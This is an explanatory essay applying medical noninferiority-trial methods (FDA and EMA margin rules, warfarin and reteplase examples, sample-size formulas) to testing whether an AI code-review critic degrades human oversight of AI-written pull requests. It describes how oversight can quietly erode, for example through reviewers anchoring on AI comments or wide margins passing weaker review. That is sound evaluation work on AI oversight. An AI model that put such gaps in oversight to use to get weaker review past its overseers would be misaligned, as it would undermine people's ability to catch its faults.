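# Noninferiority margins and biocreep in judging whether AI assistance degrades human oversight

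## What it takes to show that AI-assisted oversight is no worse

A noninferiority trial aims to show that a new arrangement is not worse than an existing one (the comparator) by more than a stated amount (the margin). The method comes from medicine, where researchers use it mostly because an effective treatment already exists and giving patients a placebo instead would be unethical. The usual reference is the US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), which explains to drug companies how to run such a trial and what it can prove. The method has known weaknesses. Margins are hard to justify, and a careless study can pass more easily than a careful one. The standard can also fall over a series of trials, which statisticians call biocreep.

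The same kind of claim now comes up in the oversight of AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system's operation and output, and intervene where necessary, to reduce the risks of using the system for a particular task. An overseer is a person who checks the system's outputs or actions and can reject, correct or report them. The definition allows for technical support, which increasingly comes from another AI system that gives the overseer critiques, summaries, flags or recommendations. Anyone who introduces this AI-assisted oversight needs to know whether assisted overseers still catch what unassisted ones would have caught.

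The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum explain that testers must choose between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take a lot of resources. A noninferiority study is an experiment of this second kind.

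### Code review with and without an AI critic

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write software. The agent submits its work as pull requests, which are proposed edits that someone must approve before they join the shared code. The overseers are human reviewers, and an evaluator assigns them at random to two groups. The first group reviews the changes with ordinary tools, and this unassisted review is the comparator. The second group also sees comments that an AI critic has already posted on what look like bugs. The evaluator has planted faults in some of the changes, and so knows the right answer for each faulty change.

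Critics of this kind are already in use. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes one that sends a team of AI agents to every pull request, ranks the bugs they find by severity and leaves approval to a human. Anthropic built it because code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year and review had become a bottleneck.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found the same strain on reviewers at a software company with several hundred engineers, whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level and the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to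 about 21%. The share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in the open-source AI repositories of 224 organisations, humans typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points.

Under this kind of pressure, an evaluator may reasonably ask for "no worse" rather than "better". The company wants the critic for speed and volume, and would be content if reviewers caught as many faults as before in less time. Similarly, in medicine, Schumi and Wittes (2011) explain in *Through the looking glass* that a treatment that is not much worse than the standard one may still be attractive if it has fewer side effects or is easier to take.

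Reviewers can catch slightly fewer of the faults in each change they read and still catch more faults overall, if they read more changes. Take the 68% coverage from He and colleagues, and suppose that reviewers catch 80% of the faults in the changes they read, that unread changes contain faults just as often, and that nothing else catches the faults in unread changes. Review then stops about 54% of all faults. If a critic lowered the catch rate to 78% but saved reviewers enough time to read every change, review would stop 78% of all faults. This gain depends on the critic actually saving that time, which a noninferiority test on faults caught does not measure, so the evaluator must measure review time as well.

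A good critic might seem able to meet a higher standard than "no worse" easily. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 1,000 past pull requests in 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. The best AI reviewer identified the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Humans alone had caught 50%, and the combined findings covered 82.1%.

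However, that comparison did not test people reviewing with an AI critic. The 50% reflects how Yang and colleagues built the benchmark, in which reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged and the other half came to light only afterwards. The 82.1% combines all of the first half with the 64.2% of the second half that the AI reviewer found. This assumes that reviewers who saw the AI's comments would still find everything they had found without them. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. In its experiment, 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automatically generated review, and those who had one tended to concentrate on the places it pointed to and search less elsewhere. An AI critic can therefore find additional bugs while causing reviewers to miss some they would otherwise have caught, so the net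 effect has to be measured.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

The evaluator needs two numbers for each group. The catch rate, or sensitivity, is the share of faulty cases that the overseer identifies. In the running case, a planted fault counts as caught only when the reviewer points to that fault, so rejecting the change over a badly named variable does not count. The false-alarm rate, or one minus specificity, is the share of sound cases that the overseer wrongly flags. To measure it, the evaluator has to mix in some changes that have no faults.

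Neither the catch rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, because a reviewer can get a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything or a false-alarm rate of zero by approving everything. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse the problem using signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a person can tell faulty cases from sound ones and how readily that person calls a case faulty.

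A reviewer who catches 80% of faults with a 10% false-alarm rate can raise the catch rate to 90% just by flagging more readily, without getting any better at reading code. The false-alarm rate then rises to 20% in the simplest version of the theory, where the evidence for a fault is normally distributed with equal spread for faulty and sound changes. If 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty, the reviewer now catches 45 faults instead of 40, but wrongly flags 190 sound changes instead of 95. A critic that comments on nearly everything could push reviewers in this direction, and the shift would look like an improvement in a study that measured only catch rates. A reassuring critic might instead make reviewers less ready to flag, which would lower both rates.

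Published figures on AI reviewers seldom include a false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound changes that a reviewer wrongly flags. Yang and colleagues measured only how many known bugs each system found. Anthropic reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of its tool's findings as incorrect, but that is a share of findings, not of sound changes, and it counts only the mistakes that engineers noticed and marked. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of humans'. This hints that many of the agents' comments were unneeded, though a team can also turn down a suggestion that is correct but trivial.

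One reason for the gap is that false alarms are hard to count. To count them, one must be sure that a change is sound, but ordinary code often contains undiscovered bugs. Yang and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks because they could penalise an AI reviewer for a valid finding that the original human reviewers had missed.

A study of the running case should therefore set separate margins for the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, and require the assisted group to pass on both. The FDA warns that running several tests at the usual confidence level can inflate the risk of a false positive. That happens when passing any one test would be enough, so requiring the group to pass both avoids it. However, requiring both also makes a harmless assistant less likely to pass. If it has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the two rates are measured on different changes, its chance of passing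 both is about 81%.

### The hypotheses and the decision rule

Write C for the true catch rate of the unassisted reviewers, T for that of the assisted reviewers and M for the margin. The quantity of interest is the loss, C − T, which is negative if the critic helps. The test sets two hypotheses against each other:

- H0: C − T ≥ M. The assisted reviewers are worse by at least the margin.
- H1: C − T < M. They are worse by less than the margin, if they are worse at all.

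A noninferiority test starts from the assumption that the loss is unacceptable, whereas an ordinary test for a difference starts from the assumption that the two groups perform alike. Whoever wants to introduce the critic therefore has to show that the loss is acceptable.

The evaluator computes a two-sided 95% confidence interval for C − T, which is the range of values for the true loss that are compatible with the data. If the upper limit, the worst loss in that range, is below the margin M, the study has shown noninferiority. A critic whose true loss equals M has a 2.5% chance of passing. The lower limit does not affect the decision.

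In an invented example, each group reviews 400 changes with planted faults. The unassisted reviewers catch 320 (80%) and the assisted reviewers catch 312 (78%), an observed loss of 2 points. The standard error of the loss is the square root of (0.80 × 0.20)/400 + (0.78 × 0.22)/400, or about 2.9 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 5.6, so the 95% interval for the loss runs from about −3.6 to +7.6 points. Schumi and Wittes subtract in the other direction, so their difference would be −2 points, their interval would run from −7.6 to +3.6, and their margin is a negative number that the lower limit must stay above.

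The critic fails with a margin of 5 points, because a loss of 7.6 points is still possible, but passes with a margin of 10. Because the same reviewers and data can produce either result, the evaluator has to fix the margin before seeing any results and justify it. In medicine, the justification comes from earlier trials of the comparator and a judgment about how much of its benefit patients can acceptably lose.

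### What the interval does and does not show

A failure at 5 points means that the study could not exclude a loss of that size from assistance. The failure alone does not show that the loss is larger than 5 points. Schumi and Wittes write that the opposite of "non-inferior" is "not non-inferior", and that inferiority is a separate finding. The table shows the worked example alongside four other invented results for the running case.

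| Planted faults per group | Catch rate, unassisted and assisted | Loss, with 95% interval (points) | Significant difference? | Noninferior at 5 points? | Noninferior at 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80%, 65% | 15 (−4.3 to 34.3) | No | No | No |
| 100 | 80%, 80% | 0 (−11.1 to 11.1) | No | No | No |
| 400 | 80%, 78% | 2 (−3.6 to 7.6) | No | No | Yes |
| 4,000 | 80%, 78% | 2 (0.2 to 3.8) | Yes, assisted worse | Yes | Yes |
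| 400 | 80%, 86% | −6 (−11.2 to −0.8) | Yes, assisted better | Yes | Yes |

The smallest study shows why "no significant difference" is not evidence of noninferiority. The assisted reviewers' catch rate was 15 points lower, but a conventional test would find no significant difference because the interval includes zero. It also includes a loss of 34 points. A safety test should favor larger studies, but a study can always reach a non-significant result by being small enough. Even identical catch rates prove little with 100 faults per group, as the second row shows. The FDA also gives an example of a trial whose estimated difference is exactly zero but which fails because its interval extends past the margin.

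For example, as a rough check on quality in their field study, He and colleagues tested whether developers were more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository soon after one of their AI-written changes was merged. The differences were 0.3 percentage points within 7 days and 0.6 within 14, neither significant (p = 0.78 and 0.63). He and colleagues read this, along with flat rates of reverted changes, as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they add that they cannot rule out some loss of quality. They are right to be cautious, because the 95% confidence limits, calculated back from the p-values, are roughly 2 to 2.5 points on either side of each estimate. Deciding whether an increase of 3 points in follow-up fixes would matter requires a margin, which the study had no reason to set.

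The fourth row has the same catch rates as the worked example and ten times as many planted faults. Its interval lies wholly below 5 points, so the assisted reviewers are noninferior, but it also lies wholly above zero, so they are significantly worse. The data show that the critic lowers the catch rate, but by less than 5 points. The FDA illustrates this outcome with a drug that meets the noninferiority standard while being "actually inferior" to the control. Schumi and Wittes give a numerical example where the margin is 3 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.7 in the control's favour. If the company in the running case reported only "noninferior", it would leave out the more informative half of the result. A reader who sees the interval can weigh a loss of between 0.2 and 3.8 points against the time saved.

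The same interval can be used to test superiority and equivalence. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) compares the three tests. Superiority requires the whole interval to favour the new arrangement, as in the last row of the table, and equivalence requires it to lie within the margin on both sides of zero. The critic in the last row is noninferior and superior, but it is not equivalent even at a margin of 10 points, because it may raise the catch rate by as much as 11.2 points. The critic in the fourth row meets the formal test of equivalence at 5 points even though it is significantly worse. Noninferiority alone is a weaker claim than equivalence, and the FDA holds that a successful noninferiority trial will only rarely justify calling two drugs equivalent or similar.

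An evaluator who has shown noninferiority may then test for superiority on the same confidence interval without a statistical penalty. Going from superiority to noninferiority is riskier, because the company could fail to find a significant gain from its critic and then pick a margin wide enough to fit the interval it had obtained. The FDA does not accept an unplanned conclusion of this kind. A study can fall back on noninferiority only if it fixed the margin beforehand and had the other features of a noninferiority trial from the start.

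The European Medicines Agency also notes that passing a test against a margin does not guarantee a favourable decision on a drug, since regulators weigh safety and trial quality too. A company would similarly weigh which faults the assisted reviewers missed, how serious those faults were, and what the reviewers did with the time they gained.

### How many planted faults the claim requires

The price of the claim depends above all on the margin. For two independent groups of equal size, the number of planted faults that each group must review is approximately

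n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [C(1 − C) + T(1 − T)] / [M − (C − T)]²

where C, T and M are proportions. The 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% risk of passing a critic whose true loss equals the margin. The 1.28 corresponds to a power of 90%, power being the chance that the study passes if the true rates are the ones in the formula. The denominator is the distance between the true loss and the margin.

If both true catch rates are 80%, a study needs about 336 planted faults per group for a 10-point margin, about 1,345 for a 5-point margin and about 8,400 for a 2-point margin. Halving the margin quadruples the number of faults needed. With 400 faults per group, the worked example had a 94% chance of passing at a 10-point margin if the critic did no harm. At a 5-point margin the chance was only 42%, so the study was more likely to fail than pass even with a harmless critic.

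Small differences in true performance change these numbers a great deal, as the next table shows for an unassisted catch rate of 80%.

| True assisted catch rate | 10-point margin | 5-point margin | 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 224 | 660 | 2,020 |
| 80% | 336 | 1,345 | 8,400 |
| 78% | 544 | 3,871 | no number suffices |

Showing that a critic is noninferior takes far fewer faults if the critic helps a little than if it makes no difference. With a 5-point margin, a critic that makes oversight 2 points worse needs almost three times as many faults as one that makes no difference. With a 2-point margin, that critic is exactly on the boundary, and its chance of passing stays at 2.5% however large the study is. Designers of noninferiority studies often assume that the two arrangements perform identically, which makes the study too small if the assistant is actually slightly worse.

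Measuring the false-alarm rate requires a separate sample of sound changes. If both groups wrongly flag 10% of them, a test with a 5-point margin and the same power needs about 757 sound changes per group, in addition to the faulty ones.

Some reviewers are better than others, so twenty changes read by one person carry less information than twenty read by twenty people. All these figures ignore this and treat every review as an independent observation. If each reviewer works in only one group, the standard correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of planted faults per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same reviewer. With 20 faults each and a modest correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. A 5-point margin then requires about 2,620 planted faults per group instead of 1,345, which means about 131 reviewers per group.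 By comparison, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* recorded more than 50 hours of reviewing from 29 reviewers in total.

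## How medicine justifies a margin

In the running case, the same critic failed at a margin of 5 points and passed at a margin of 10, so how much we can trust the finding depends on the reasons for the margin. Drug regulators expect a trial's sponsor, usually the company that makes the new drug, to justify the margin in two steps. The sponsor first sets M1, a conservative estimate of the comparator's whole effect over doing nothing. Clinicians then judge M2, the largest acceptable loss of that effect, and M2 becomes the margin.

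M1 comes first because most noninferiority trials have no placebo group. The sponsor therefore has to argue indirectly that the new drug works. If the comparator beats placebo by at least 10 points, and the new drug falls short of the comparator by less than 10, then the new drug must beat placebo too. With a margin above 10, a drug with no effect could pass. So the FDA never allows an M2 larger than M1, even when the comparator's effect is so small that clinicians might consider a larger loss unimportant.

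### Estimating M1 from placebo trials

The sponsor collects the randomised trials that tested the comparator against placebo and pools them in a meta-analysis, which gives an average effect with a confidence interval. The FDA wants all relevant trials in the pool, because leaving out one that found no effect makes the comparator look better than it is. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the analysis has to allow for that, which widens the interval.

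M1 is usually the end of the 95% confidence interval for the comparator's effect that lies closest to no effect. Using the average would be risky because the true effect is about as likely to be below it as above it, and meeting a margin larger than the true effect doesn't show that the new treatment works. A single earlier trial can't show how much the effect varies between trials, so the FDA suggests a 99% interval as a cautious option when there is only one, though the smaller M1 often requires a very large new trial.

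Six placebo-controlled trials published between 1989 and 1993 tested warfarin, a blood thinner that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. Patients on warfarin had 0.361 times as many strokes and related events as patients on placebo, with an interval from 0.248 to 0.527. The cautious end, 0.527, corresponds to a 47% reduction in risk. Dividing 1 by 0.527 gives an M1 of 1.898, so patients who lost all of warfarin's benefit would have about 1.9 times as many strokes as patients who kept it.

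Six large trials also tested whether aspirin prevents death after a heart attack, but they yield no usable M1. In the largest, 10.9% of patients on aspirin died, compared with 9.7% on placebo. The pooled risk ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no effect. Dropping the largest trial would give a better figure, but the FDA would reject that without a good clinical or scientific reason. The FDA concludes that a noninferiority trial on mortality cannot use aspirin as its comparator.

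Some treatments, such as antibiotics for bacterial pneumonia, have no placebo-controlled trials. For pneumonia, the FDA relies on observational records, the latest from the 1960s. In those records, 31% to 82% of untreated patients died, compared with 5% to 17% of treated patients, though the 82% figure comes from only 17 people. The gap is so large that the FDA accepts a margin of about 10 percentage points on mortality without a formal M1. It would not accept the same reasoning if 40% of patients recovered untreated and 55% recovered with the drug, because a change in how doctors define the disease or care for patients could easily produce a 15-point difference.

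### Judging M2, and the reteplase case

The FDA illustrates the whole sequence with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. The comparator was streptokinase, an older drug of the same kind.

1. The pooled placebo-controlled trials showed that streptokinase lowered mortality by 2.6 percentage points.
2. The lower limit of the 95% interval was 2.1 points, which became M1.
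3. Clinicians decided that a new drug must not lose more than half of streptokinase's benefit. Half of 2.1 is 1.05, so M2 was 1.05 points.
4. A trial called INJECT compared reteplase with streptokinase and ruled out an increase in mortality of 1.05 points. The FDA approved the drug.

Streptokinase saved at least 21 lives per 1,000 patients, and the margin allowed reteplase to save at most about 10 fewer. The margin preserves half of that conservative estimate. If streptokinase's true effect was the pooled average of 2.6 percentage points, a drug that lost 1.05 points would still keep about 60% of it.

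The first three steps depend on whether the effect is expressed as a relative or an absolute reduction. Mortality in the placebo groups had been falling over the years, so the same relative reduction saved fewer lives. In the FDA's hypothetical example, a drug that prevents a quarter of bad outcomes has an effect of 20 percentage points in an older setting where the placebo rate is 80%, but only 5 points in a newer one where it is 20%. A 20-point margin taken from the older setting would be four times the drug's whole effect in the newer one.

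For later clot-dissolving drugs, the FDA therefore used relative risk. Tenecteplase was tested against alteplase, which cut the risk of death to at most 0.78 of the risk on placebo. Preserving half of that reduction allowed tenecteplase a risk of 0.89 relative to placebo, and 0.89 divided by 0.78 is 1.14. The trial therefore had to show that mortality on tenecteplase was less than 14% higher than on alteplase. The upper limit for the increase was 10.4%, and the FDA approved the drug.

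Half of an effect can be calculated in more than one way. For warfarin the FDA halved the effect on a logarithmic scale, which turns an M1 of 1.898 into an M2 of 1.378. The method it used for tenecteplase would have given 1.449. The trial of the new blood thinner, ximelagatran, found 1.39 times as many strokes as on warfarin, with a confidence interval from 0.91 to 2.12. The choice of method made no difference because the upper limit exceeded even M1, so the trial could not even show that ximelagatran was better than placebo.

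Preserving half of the established drug's benefit has become usual in heart and circulation trials. The FDA acknowledges that this is partly because preserving 60% or more would make the trials impractically large. For example, requiring the reteplase trial to preserve three quarters of streptokinase's benefit instead of half would have roughly quadrupled its size. Antibiotics have much larger effects, and their trials commonly use margins of 10 to 15 percentage points.

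The FDA also treats M2 less strictly than M1. A trial that fails to rule out M1 gives no assurance of any effect, but a trial that shows 48% of the control's effect is preserved, instead of the planned 50%, may still be acceptable. Drug companies had complained that the 2010 draft guidance defined M2 "vaguely" and "subjectively", and Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reported that the final version did not redefine it.

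### The fixed-margin and synthesis methods

The procedure so far is the fixed-margin method, also called the 95%-95% method because it uses one 95% interval for the earlier trials and another for the new one. In an example from the European Medicines Agency's 2025 draft, a comparator beats placebo by 13 points on an outcome scale, with an interval from 10 to 16, so M1 is 10. A margin of 4 then preserves at least (10 − 4)/10, or 60%, of the comparator's effect. In the new trial, the new drug does 5 points better than the comparator, a loss of −5, with an interval from −11 to 1. The worst loss in that range is 1 point, which is less than the margin of 4, so the drug passes.

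The synthesis method never fixes a number for M1. It combines the earlier trials and the new one into a single estimate of how the new drug would have done against placebo. Write H for the comparator's estimated effect over placebo in the earlier trials and L for the estimated loss in the new trial, with standard errors SE_H and SE_N. The new drug's estimated effect over placebo is H − L. It counts as better than placebo if:

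- Fixed-margin method: H − L > 1.96 × (SE_H + SE_N)
- Synthesis method: H − L > 1.96 × √(SE_H² + SE_N²)

The fixed-margin line rearranges the familiar rule that the upper limit of the loss, L + 1.96 × SE_N, must lie below M1, which is H − 1.96 × SE_H. Requiring a preserved fraction q means multiplying both H and SE_H by (1 − q) in either line.

The square root is the correct standard error for a sum of two independent estimates, because their errors partly cancel. Adding the standard errors amounts to assuming that the earlier trials overestimated the comparator's effect and the new trial overestimated the new drug's. In the agency's example, SE_H is 1.53 and SE_N is 3.06, so the sum is 4.59 and the square root is 3.42. The estimated effect over placebo is 18 points under both methods, but the interval runs from 9.0 to 27.0 with the fixed margin and from 11.3 to 24.7 with synthesis. If the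 comparator works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones, a drug no better than placebo would, with these standard errors, pass the synthesis test 2.5% of the time and the fixed-margin test only about 0.4% of the time.

The two methods can disagree about real drugs. Xeloda, a tablet for advanced bowel cancer, was compared with an older combination of two drugs, 5-fluorouracil and leucovorin. Ten earlier trials of the combination against 5-fluorouracil alone served in place of placebo trials. Patients without leucovorin had a death rate 1.264 times as high, with a confidence interval from 1.09 to 1.46, so M1 was a hazard ratio (a ratio of death rates) of 1.09. In one of Xeloda's two noninferiority trials, the death rates were practically identical, but the upper limit of the confidence interval was 1.18, so the trial failed to rule out M1 by the fixed-margin method. The synthesis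 method showed from the same data that Xeloda lost no more than 90% of the combination's benefit, and so kept some of it. The other trial showed a loss of no more than 39%. The target had been a loss of at most 50%, but the FDA relaxed it because there were two trials. The FDA also considered that more tumours shrank on Xeloda and that the drug closely resembles 5-fluorouracil.

Both methods depend on a fair selection of earlier trials, on the comparator's effect being the same now as it was then (the constancy assumption), and on the new trial being capable of detecting a loss (assay sensitivity). The synthesis method makes no allowance for error in the constancy assumption, because it treats old and new data as if they came from one randomised trial. The fixed-margin method makes some, because it adds the standard errors of the old and new estimates, whereas the synthesis method takes the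 square root of the sum of their squares. The sum is 41% larger than the root when the two standard errors are equal, but barely exceeds it when one is much larger than the other. The European Medicines Agency points out that nobody knows the size of this allowance until the new trial is over, and that it may be too small. It therefore usually expects sponsors to set the preserved fraction of the comparator's effect clearly above zero under either method.

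With a fixed margin, clinicians can also debate a specific number of points or deaths before the trial starts, and statisticians can use that number to calculate the sample size. With the synthesis method, the sponsor can fix in advance only the fraction of the control's effect that must be preserved.

### Where the regulators differ

The American guidance has been final since 2016, but the European text is still a draft. Public consultation closed on 31 May 2026, and in August 2026 EMA's web page still listed the *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* as "Draft: consultation closed". The final version may differ from the positions below.

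The agencies' most basic disagreement is over the purpose of a preserved fraction. The FDA uses it to express a clinical judgment about how much of the old drug's benefit patients should keep. Doubts about whether the old effect still holds may separately lead the sponsor to reduce M1, but the FDA wants specific reasons for the reduction instead of an automatic halving. The European Medicines Agency treats the preserved fraction mainly as a buffer against those doubts, which helps to show that the new drug beats placebo. If the sponsor also wants to claim that the new drug is not unacceptably worse than the comparator, the European draft requires a clinical justification of the margin, and a preserved fraction alone is not enough.

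The European objection is that a large effect does not make a large loss acceptable. The FDA's margin for clot-dissolving drugs allowed about 1 extra death per 100 patients, while its margin for pneumonia allows about 10. A death matters equally in both diseases, and the main difference is that antibiotics save far more people than streptokinase did, so there is more benefit to lose. Ten percentage points is also close to what a rule of one half would give, since the effect in the oldest pneumonia records is at least 21 points. However, the FDA describes the 10-point margin as clinically appropriate, and it says elsewhere that large effects may call for a stricter M2, because a trial can then preserve more of the effect without becoming too big.

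The European Medicines Agency wants sponsors to explain what the loss would mean to patients rather than give only a fraction. Sponsors should refer to earlier trials in which people judged a difference of a given size to be relevant or irrelevant, and consult specialists or patient representatives where such evidence is limited. The agency expects the margin to be smaller than the smallest difference that patients would find important, and considerably smaller than the effect of the weakest treatment that doctors still accept as effective.

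The FDA and the European Medicines Agency also disagree about when a new drug's other advantages should count. The FDA permits a wider M2 for a drug with fewer serious side effects, better tolerability or another important advantage. The European agency agrees that such an advantage can make up for a modest loss of benefit, but only when regulators assess the finished trial. It does not let a sponsor widen the margin at the planning stage based on assumed advantages, because the drug could pass and then turn out to have just as many side effects as the old one. The sponsor should instead show in the same trial that the drug beats placebo and is superior to the comparator on side effects.

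The agencies differ less here than they first appear to, because one passage of the American guidance requires the drug to have been "shown" to have the advantage. If earlier trials have already established it, the FDA's position is easy to defend. The European rule matters most for advantages that sponsors only hope to find.

The European Medicines Agency writes that "it is not good practice to define an arbitrary achievable margin". If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a relevant loss, the sponsor should admit that it cannot support the claim of noninferiority. This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's explanation that it usually requires a drug to preserve half of the effect partly because a higher fraction would need too many patients. The European position is more logical, since an expensive trial does not make patients any more willing to lose benefit. However, applying it strictly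 would prevent some trials of drugs for serious diseases in which a placebo is unethical and the effects are small. The FDA's compromise still guarantees that an approved drug has some effect, because the trial must exclude a loss as large as M1 whatever the sponsor can afford.

The regulators accept the synthesis method for different purposes. The FDA generally wants the more cautious fixed-margin method for M1 and accepts synthesis for M2. The European Medicines Agency may accept a well-justified synthesis for showing that a drug beats placebo, but it excludes synthesis when the margin needs a clinical justification, because the method doesn't produce a specific margin for clinicians to assess.

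### The margins that trials actually use

In *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation of Treatment*, Gladstone and Vach (2014) studied how often noninferiority trials lead to a worse treatment being accepted. They collected 174 trials with stated margins. Four leading medical journals published 112 of these between 2005 and 2011, and the other 62 came from two public trial registers, which are less likely than journals to contain only successes. Industry sponsored about 70% of the trials. The table gives their margins.

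| Type of outcome | Trials | Median margin | Middle half of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, such as cured or not cured | 112 | 10 percentage points | 4 to 12 points |
| Continuous, such as blood pressure | 38 | 0.42 standard deviations | 0.31 to 0.54 |
| Survival, as a hazard ratio | 24 | 0.82 | 0.73 to 0.86 |

The comparators in the binary trials had an average success rate of 82%, so a margin of 10 points would allow failures to rise from 18% to 28% of patients, an increase of more than half. Gladstone and Vach also express the margins as odds ratios, where the odds are successes per failure. The median was 0.57, so a typical trial allowed the new treatment to have a little over half the comparator's odds of success.

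One way to judge the width of these margins is to compare them with the improvements that drug trials usually try to detect. Gladstone and Vach calculate that a superiority trial becomes feasible, with about 530 patients per group, once the new treatment is better by 0.2 standard deviations. The median margin for continuous outcomes was twice that. For binary outcomes, they put the threshold at an odds ratio of 1.5, and about three quarters of the trials had margins that allowed a loss larger than a gain of that size. Many trials would thus have accepted a loss that researchers would have considered well worth detecting if it had been a gain. In survival trials, however, most margins were narrower than the corresponding threshold.

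Of the 174 trials, 134 concluded that the new treatment was noninferior and another 16 that it was superior, a success rate of 86%. Wide margins could explain this rate, but it could also be high because researchers tend to run these trials only on treatments that already look about as good as the comparator.

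## Setting a margin for human oversight

In oversight, the counterpart of a placebo is no human review. Automatic tests would still run on every change, so M1 is a conservative estimate of what unassisted reviewers add to those tests. If using an assistant eliminated all of that benefit, the company would be paying for reviews that catch nothing the tests miss.

Suppose that automatic tests alone catch 40% of faults, and tests and human review together catch 55%. The reviewers add 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 21. M1 is the lower end of that interval, 9 points, and preserving half of it gives an M2 of 4.5 points. The 10-point margin typical of drug trials with yes-or-no outcomes would be larger than M1. If the reviewers' true contribution is 9 points, an assistant that makes them miss every fault causes a 9-point loss. That is within the 10-point margin, so the assistant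 would pass as noninferior in a large enough study. The 4.5-point margin requires about 2,570 planted faults per group, compared with about 520 for the 10-point margin.

The evaluator also has to be clear about which faults the percentages refer to. The 15 points are a share of all faults, including those the tests catch. Reviewers can only catch faults in the remaining 60%, and they catch a quarter of these. An evaluator who plants only faults that pass the tests would therefore see an unassisted catch rate of about 25%, with an M1 of 15 points and an M2 of 7.5. A 10-point margin is below M1 on that scale, but it still allows two thirds of M1 to be lost with the assistant.

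M1 can also be too large to be of much help. In the running case, unassisted reviewers caught 320 of 400 planted faults, or 80%. If all 400 had passed the automatic tests, only human review could have caught them, so the reviewers' contribution is the whole 80%. The interval runs from about 76% to 84%, so M1 is 76 points. A margin of half that, 38 points, would let the share of missed faults rise from 20% to 58%. This is an extreme case of the European objection to preserved fractions. M1 protects oversight where reviewers add little to the tests, but the margin needs another justification where they add a lot.

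There is no M1 for false alarms. Without human review, no reviewer wrongly flags a sound change, so unassisted review can only add false alarms and has no benefit to preserve on this measure. The margin for the false-alarm rate has to be based on how much harm a false alarm does.

### What maintainers add to automatic tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) comes close to measuring M1 for AI-written code. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers of three open-source projects to review patches that five AI models had written for 95 real issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The main analysis covers patches that had already passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark.

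On average, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would have merged (standard error 2.2). The maintainers thus turned down about 63% of the 265 patches that had passed. If the gap is treated as the effect of human review, the cautious, lower end of its confidence interval would give an M1 of about 30 points.

However, a rejected patch is not necessarily faulty. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they rejected 32% of those. METR adjusts for this strictness by dividing the merge rates by 68%, which reduces the gap to 24.2 points, but the adjustment does not give a catch rate. If 32% were the false-alarm rate for sound patches, the 63% rejection rate could arise because 46% of the AI patches were faulty and the maintainers caught them all, or because all the AI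 patches were faulty and the maintainers caught 63%. Some rejections also concerned style or project standards, which would not count as faults in the running case.

The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Later models make different mistakes, and reviewers of their work may add more or less to what the tests catch.

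An evaluator who planted the faults would have an answer key. The no-review group would then take almost no effort, since it consists of running the automatic tests on the same changes. The ethical objection to a placebo group does not apply, because leaving a planted fault unreviewed in a test copy of the code harms nobody.

### Absolute and relative losses

When unassisted reviewers catch 80% of faults, a loss of 5 percentage points raises the share missed from 20% to 25%. When they catch 98%, the same loss raises it from 2% to 7%, so three and a half times as many faults get through. Yet the preserved fraction, the share of the original catch rate that assisted reviewers keep, is nearly the same in both cases (94% and 95%).

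The evaluator could instead limit the relative increase in misses. If misses may rise by at most a quarter, the margin is 5 points for reviewers who catch 80% of faults but only half a point for reviewers who catch 98%. At a 98% catch rate, ruling out a loss of half a point takes about 16,500 planted faults per group, while ruling out a loss of 5 points takes about 165. At 80%, ruling out a loss of 5 points takes 1,345. A fixed margin in points is therefore easiest to meet when reviewers are very good, which is also when it allows the largest relative increase in misses.

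It is not obvious that the relative increase in missed faults should matter. If 50 changes a month are faulty, a 5-point drop in the catch rate lets through 2.5 more faults a month whatever the baseline, and each extra missed fault does the same damage. The better argument for a relative limit is that a company with a 98% catch rate has usually paid for careful review because it considers misses very harmful. It may also have dropped other safeguards because review was so reliable. Both reasons concern harm, so an evaluator may do better to estimate the harm directly.

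### Margins based on expected harm

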